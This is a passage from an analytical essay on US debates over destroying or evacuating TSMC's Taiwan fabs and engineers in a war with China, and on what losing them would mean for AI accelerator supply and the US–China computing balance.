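McKinney found Flournoy's objection strange, since an invasion would itself do enormous damage to Taiwan and the world economy. He has a point about the arithmetic, because counting the $2 trillion against demolition requires showing that chip supplies would otherwise continue after China conquered Taiwan. If Chen was right that captured fabs would soon stop, blowing them up would add little to the loss in the first year. The extra loss would come later, because demolished fabs could not restart after a settlement, as intact ones might. Flournoy's figure does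 not separate this extra loss from the loss the invasion would cause anyway.

Moulton's remark that the idea was "actively being debated" is the most direct public statement by a serving American politician that it was discussed in Washington. He did not name the "policymakers" involved, who might have been Pentagon planners or other members of Congress.

According to FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023), Moulton also worried that the CHIPS Act, America's subsidy programme for domestic chipmaking, might lead China to conclude that the United States no longer needed Taiwan and would not defend it. He said this would make war more likely.

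### The clip on Douyin

Four days after the panel, the official account of a current affairs programme on China's Southeast Television posted a clip of Moulton on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. FTV News gives the clip's title as "Bomb TSMC to contain the mainland". The clip included his caveat that this was not necessarily the best strategy, but left out his reply to Flournoy that he was not promoting the idea.

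Some Taiwanese reporting was also careless. Taiwan News quoted Moulton as saying that "the U.S. should make it very clear" to China that it would blow up TSMC, which made an idea he had heard sound like his own recommendation.

Chiu replied on 8 May that the armed forces were there to defend Taiwan's people, materials and strategic resources, and would not tolerate anyone who wanted "to bomb this or that". He said that bombing a facility in Taiwan went beyond defence norms even if the purpose was defensive. Taken literally, this also rejects the McKinney and Harris proposal that Taiwan should wreck its own fabs, although reporters had asked him only about American bombs. His reply was an official statement of what Taiwan would accept and gave no information about American intentions.

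Talk of bombing TSMC was already a commercial problem for Taipei in peacetime, and officials at the same day's hearing also had to respond to comments by Warren Buffett. His company had bought about $4 billion of TSMC shares in 2022 and sold most of them within months, and he had just told his shareholders, "I don't like its location". The Washington Times reports that Lin Chuan-neng of the economics ministry promised to show the world that Taiwan was "stable and safe".

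Premier Chen Chien-jen said on 9 May that the video had taken Moulton out of context, and he told journalists to check the facts before reporting. Liu Shih-fang, a DPP legislator, called the message a "cognitive warfare campaign", a term used in Taiwan for Chinese attempts to shape public opinion. Hung Mong-kai of the KMT was more troubled by the idea itself, and said that destroying TSMC in a conflict would make it seem like a crime to own a precious jade.

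Foreign Minister Joseph Wu complained the next day that some media had used the remark to suggest that many Americans supported bombing TSMC. On 11 May, Moulton told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the Chinese Communist Party had "selectively clipped" his comments to undermine the US-Taiwan partnership, according to Focus Taiwan's *Remarks about blowing up TSMC 'selectively clipped'* (2023). He said he had been discussing how to convey to Beijing the severe consequences of an invasion.

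The clip misled viewers about Moulton's own opinion, as he and the Taiwanese government said. But China did not invent the idea. Moulton had said that American policymakers were debating it, and his clarification, as the Taipei Times reported it, did not retract that.

Hioe (2023) objected to the remark itself, calling it a "strange misconception" that China would have no reason to attack once the fabs were gone. The Council on Foreign Relations says Beijing uses such talk to portray the United States as an untrustworthy partner. Beijing could make that argument without inventing anything, because a Taiwanese voter who watched the whole panel could still be alarmed that Americans were discussing the destruction of TSMC among themselves.

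Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, made that alarm harder to dismiss by approving of the idea and sharing the clip. Hioe noted with some amusement in *Bad Taiwan Takes* that Colby had shared it from the account of Carl Zha, a pro-Beijing influencer. In a post that month, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, Colby wrote that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". In another he wrote, "Sorry but that's not just a Taiwanese decision."

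McKinney and Harris had wanted Taiwan's leaders to make the threat and carry it out. Colby argued that the United States should have a say whether or not Taipei agreed, which is much closer to the version that Chinese accounts had been spreading since 2021. But he was a private citizen giving his opinion at the time.

### Evacuating American citizens

On 12 June 2023 The Messenger, an American news website, cited three anonymous sources as saying that the US government was preparing plans to evacuate American citizens living in Taiwan. The report was about ordinary residents. It is easy to confuse with the plans to evacuate engineers, but it had nothing to do with keeping expertise from China.

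A White House spokesman answered that there was "no indication" that the situation called for a review of the policy of not evacuating private citizens from conflict areas. Central News Agency's *Review of citizen evacuation policy for Taiwan not needed* (2023) notes that he did not say whether planning was under way.

Two days later Zhu Fenglian, a spokeswoman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, said the United States had long planned to abandon the island and could do so at any time (China Daily, 2023). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that the Chinese Communist Party was using the report to damage security cooperation between Taiwan and the United States (*China-Taiwan Weekly Update, June 16, 2023*, 2023). Governments routinely consider how to evacuate their citizens from a war zone. Beijing could present even that as a betrayal, so a list of engineers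 to fly out would be far more useful to it.

### Statements since 2025

Colby's posts resurfaced when Trump nominated him as under secretary of defense for policy, a post Flournoy had once held. On 15 January 2025 Chen Binhua, another spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office, said that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block, to be destroyed if they could not have it. Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025), which reported the remark, wrongly called Colby the nominee for deputy defense secretary. The Senate confirmed Colby that April, putting an open supporter of denying the fabs to China in charge of Pentagon policy. He wrote the posts as a private citizen, and they do not show what he did with the idea in office.

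Taiwan's government has recently been concerned with what TSMC builds abroad in peacetime. In July 2026, after the company announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States, Taiwan's Cabinet said it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). This policy concerns investment and does not cover what would happen to the factories or their staff in a war.

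Hupan Kanju, a Beijing-based social media account on Taiwan affairs, has tried to be reassuring. In August 2026, 蕃新聞 summarised its proposals for TSMC after unification, under which the company would keep its management autonomy, gain closer access to the mainland market and share its prosperity with smaller firms and Taiwanese households. The proposals are commentary, not promises from the Chinese government. But they suggest that somebody in Beijing sees a need to persuade TSMC's staff to stay, since autonomy would be worth little if the engineers had left.

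The same column opens with the claim that the American side has declared since 2021 that it would destroy TSMC if China attacked. No American government made such a declaration in any of these episodes. There is good evidence that Americans in and around government have discussed both evacuation and destruction: Bloomberg's sources described hypothetical war-gaming that included an evacuation, and Moulton said publicly that policymakers were debating destruction. None of the officials quoted in these reports announced that a plan for either had been adopted, though a secret one is possible.

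## What the loss of Taiwan's fabs or engineers would do to AI chip supply

Nearly all the world's AI computing power depends on a single foundry in Taiwan, according to a report that the Taipei Times summarised in April 2026. Losing that foundry's factories or engineers could therefore reduce the supply of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models.

### Accelerators, packaging and Arizona

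An AI accelerator consists of a processor chip (the "logic") and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined by advanced packaging. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (measured by value) and over 90 percent of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic.

In an emergency, chipmakers could in principle shift logic capacity from phones and laptops to AI chips. Somewhat under 40 percent of the three big makers' advanced capacity is outside Taiwan, about three times the share that AI used in 2025. But that figure includes processes much too old for a modern accelerator, and TSMC has the vast majority of the newest capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Samsung and Intel also can't simply manufacture a chip designed for TSMC. C.C. Wei,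 TSMC's chairman, said on the company's Q2 2026 earnings call that changing foundries takes about five years.

Packaging has no comparable reserve. TSMC does 90 percent of the industry's advanced packaging, and in June 2026 the supply of CoWoS was about 20 percent short of demand, according to Domino Theory. Wei said in July that the shortage "limits my customers' growth". ASE, one of the firms that could take some of the extra work, is also Taiwanese. Intel plans to bring a rival process to high-volume production for customers in 2027, but TrendForce cautions that its performance and reliability at scale are not yet proven.

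TSMC's Arizona site offers less protection than its size suggests. Its one working fab makes 4-nanometre chips, while the company's plants in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung already mass-produce 2-nanometre chips. A second Arizona fab, for 3-nanometre chips, is complete and receiving its machines, and should start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. TSMC has no CoWoS packaging plant in Arizona yet. In January 2026 it was still applying for a permit to build one, according to Focus Taiwan, and the technology site Live in the Future says the plant is planned to open in 2029. Until one opens, Arizona-made processors that need CoWoS have to be sent to Taiwan to be packaged into accelerators.

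TSMC has raised its Arizona commitment to $265 billion, which includes packaging plants, but Wei declined to give a firm schedule. TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

Spending on components understates how much the AI chip supply depends on Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63 percent of spending on AI chip components, packaging for 15 percent, and logic for 13 or 14 percent. Much of that memory comes from South Korea and might survive a war over Taiwan, but nobody could turn it into accelerators without the logic and packaging.

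### Whether an occupier could run the fabs

Christopher McCallion's October 2022 paper for Defense Priorities called captured fabs a "hollow prize" because they would lack foreign supplies. Besides the reliance on ASML, he cites an industry study that found at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, most of them in the United States or allied countries. He also quotes a 2021 warning from a US congressional commission that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage the machines and that repairs could take months or years. Even if the fab buildings survived the fighting, the machines inside might not work.

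McCallion assumes that the suppliers would stop supplying. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes how China might take control of TSMC without an invasion. In its 2027 scenario, Chinese live-fire exercises scare shippers and insurers away from Taiwan for three months, while Beijing promises safe passage for the chip plants' supplies. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. State-backed Chinese buyers then bid for 51 percent of the company, and Beijing offers to protect all traffic to the island once the deal closes.

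The US government could respond by banning the sale of new tools to TSMC. Collins and Erickson think that allies and powerful American companies might refuse to go along with a ban because losing the chips would hurt them. They consider TSMC several times as important to the world economy as Russia's oil exports, which Western governments hesitated to target during the war in Ukraine.

Collins and Erickson call this a low-probability contingency and doubt that owning TSMC would be enough to control it. Staff might refuse to work for a Beijing-controlled company, or might ruin production by working carelessly on purpose. To strengthen that resistance, they suggest giving employees shares that they would lose if a Chinese buyer took over.

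McCallion is probably right about the first years after an invasion. A coerced sale is a harder case for advocates of denying China the fabs, because the fabs might well keep running under Chinese ownership. With no landing to trigger an automatic demolition, an American president would have to order the destruction of factories still sending chips to American data centres.

### Remote disabling

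Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that both ASML and TSMC could remotely disable ASML's EUV machines. Kumar, retelling the report, makes the stronger claim that ASML "now places" a "kill switch" in them. There seems to have been no public confirmation or denial since, so the evidence is still one anonymously sourced report, though a plausible one given how closely ASML services its machines.

Disabling only the EUV machines would not stop older processes, which use other lithography equipment. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips without EUV, though slowly and with poor yields. An occupier who got the rest of the fab running might therefore still make usable AI chips several generations behind TSMC's best. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine could deter the next war over Taiwan. For that to work, Beijing would have to care a great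 deal about the difference between those older chips and the newest ones.

### Four outcomes

The table compares four conditions in which a conflict could leave the fabs. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not published forecasts. "Intact and supplied" assumes that China controls the company and that foreign suppliers keep dealing with it.

| Condition of the fabs | United States, first year | United States, fifth year | China, first year | China, fifth year |
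|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact and supplied | Chips keep arriving, if Beijing allows it | Still dependent on Beijing, less whatever new American fabs can make | Gains access to leading-edge chips if the staff cooperate | Could lead the world in chipmaking |
| Intact but idle | Loses most new accelerators | Taiwan's output may have resumed after a settlement | Loses Taiwan's chips and relies on its own fabs | May have some captured lines working on older processes |
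| Destroyed | Loses most new accelerators | Relies on replacement fabs elsewhere | Loses Taiwan's chips and relies on its own fabs | Has nothing in Taiwan to restart |
| Idle, with key engineers abroad | Loses most new accelerators | Replacement fabs work better and somewhat sooner | Loses Taiwan's chips and relies on its own fabs | Finds captured lines harder to restart |

Suppose the world makes 100 accelerators a month and 90 of them need a step in Taiwan, which is roughly TSMC's share of advanced packaging. If war stops that work for a year, the world loses 1,080 accelerators, whether or not the idle factories are also destroyed.

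The losses differ only once surviving fabs could resume production. If the war ends after a year and those fabs need another year of repairs, production resumes after 24 months and the total loss is 2,160. If the fabs are destroyed, production has to wait for replacements. Wei said on TSMC's Q1 2026 earnings call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. If companies start building elsewhere on the day war breaks out and need four years, the loss is 4,320, twice as much.

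Both timetables are optimistic. The congressional commission's warning suggests that repairs could take longer than a year. Four years is a reasonable estimate for replacing one fab, but replacing all of Taiwan's at once would take longer because every chipmaker would be ordering the same machines. The comparison also depends on a settlement that lets the intact fabs reopen. If the dispute keeps them closed for four years, the loss is 4,320 either way, and demolition does not reduce the United States' chip supply any further.

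After a coerced sale, by contrast, demolition could cause the entire shortage, including the loss of 1,080 accelerators in the first year. Destroying the fabs would do the world little harm only if something else had already stopped production.

Customers have few spare accelerators to get them through the first months of a shortage. Wei told analysts that TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips do not end up in inventory. As a result, most accelerators are put to use right away. TSMC's half-finished wafers would be useless if its machines stopped.

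### What evacuated engineers could do

Flying out 2,000 engineers would not move much production in the first year, because the fabs they needed would not exist yet and they could not speed up ASML's deliveries. On the July call, an analyst said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. The engineers would also be separated from the chemical suppliers and repair firms around Taiwan's science parks.

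Evacuated engineers could help most at fabs where the building and machines are already in place. If war came in 2027, that would mean TSMC's second Arizona fab. From 2028 it would also include the company's second fab in Japan, which will make 3-nanometre chips. TSMC's first Japanese fab would be little use for accelerators, because it makes older kinds of chip. Starting up a new fab takes one to two years, partly because engineers have to find out why some chips come out defective, and experienced engineers do this faster. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described finding engineering talent as a "huge problem" for TSMC in the United States.

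In the calculation above, if the engineers shortened the wait for replacement fabs from four years to three and a half, that would save 540 accelerators, all in the fourth year. This would help, but people usually expect more when they hear that America could save TSMC by evacuating its engineers.

An evacuation would need to include specialists in CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, as well as people who work on wafers. Packaging already limits supply more than wafer production does, so evacuating only the wafer workers could leave Arizona with more processors than anyone could package. The packaging specialists would also need a plant to work in.

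The engineers might matter more to future chips than to current ones, since TSMC's research is in Taiwan too. Wei says it takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, TSMC's next one, and bring it to high volume. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028. If the research staff were scattered or trapped, the United States could spend five years rebuilding the factories of 2026 and still have no newer process to run in them. Evacuating researchers would preserve some of that work, though they would still need an experimental production line.

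### Which country would lose more in AI

Accelerators already installed in data centres would keep working after the fabs stopped, so the United States would begin a shortage with a large advantage. Nvidia's chips provide 60 percent of AI computing power, followed by Google's and Amazon's, while Huawei's provide a small share, according to the report in the Taipei Times. These figures count chips by designer, not location, and some of Nvidia's are in China, so they don't give an exact ratio between the two countries. But they suggest that China's own industry has supplied only a little of the world's total.

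American companies would lose more new chips than Chinese companies would, because they buy more of TSMC's output and US export controls have already kept many of the best accelerators from China. But if supply to both countries stopped completely, the ratio between their existing stocks would stay about the same, so the US would keep its lead.

The American lead in computing power would shrink if China kept making chips while the United States could not get new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has ten times China's computing power and can add nothing, while Chinese factories each year add half of what China had at the start. China would need 18 years to catch up. If its total instead grew by half every year, it would need less than six. So the American lead would probably last through a short war, but a shortage of five years or more could erase much of it, depending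 on how fast Chinese production grew.

That growth is hard to predict. When McCallion wrote, SMIC had only just produced a 7-nanometre chip, and he put it about four years behind the leading firms. SMIC has since had four years to improve. But Huawei's present share overstates what Chinese fabs can make, because TSMC reportedly made some of Huawei's AI processors. Chinese fabs also use American and Japanese equipment, and a war would probably end the supply of parts for it. The United States would still have some output from Intel, Samsung and TSMC's Arizona fabs, if it could get the chips packaged.

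This comparison provides the best argument for denying China the fabs, which applies much more to the fifth year than to the first. If captured production lines worked even moderately well, they could add to China's output while American companies were still waiting for new factories. Demolishing the fabs would prevent that but make the recovery slower.

### The economic cost and whether to fight over it

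The cost estimates McCallion cites predate the AI boom. A 2021 industry study estimated that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue, nearly 12 times the $42 billion the foundries then earned in a year. TSMC alone took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its results so far and fourth-quarter forecast imply about $176 billion for the year. If the old ratio still held, electronics makers would lose about $2 trillion. The ratio may well have changed, since TSMC has raised its prices and now sells far more AI chips, but $490 billion is clearly too low.

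The same study estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would cost at least $350 billion and take at least three years. The cost estimate also looks low, because TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona alone while expecting to keep most of its advanced capacity in Taiwan.

A war would cost far more than losing the chips. McCallion cites a 2016 RAND study, which estimated that a year of severe fighting would reduce American GDP by 5 to 10 percent and China's by 25 to 35 percent. He concludes that it makes no sense for the United States to fight such a war to avoid a chip shortage.

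Lyle Goldstein, also of Defense Priorities, updates that argument in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026). He welcomes TSMC's American factories but worries that the investment "may come to seem like a large bribe" to secure military protection. He argues that protecting fabs in Taiwan cannot justify American intervention against a highly motivated nuclear power close to its own shores.

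Goldstein objects to Taiwanese officials telling Americans that the island is indispensable. A week earlier, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung had written in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States needs Taiwan to win the AI race with China, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). In the passages Voice of America quotes, the State Department replied by praising trade and investment but did not mention defence. Some Americans agree with Lin, including Benard and Feith (2026), who in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* call the island the centre of the world's most important "tech stack" and reject treating it as a bargaining chip.

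Lin is right about the dependence, at least until Arizona has packaging plants and many more fabs. But Goldstein can accept this and still hold to his conclusion. American intervention would be unlikely to preserve the chip supply once a war had begun, because the fighting would probably shut down the fabs whoever won. The better economic argument for defending Taiwan is that a credible American commitment might prevent the war and keep the fabs open. McCallion also doubts this argument, because he thinks a military build-up could persuade Beijing to attack before its chances got worse.
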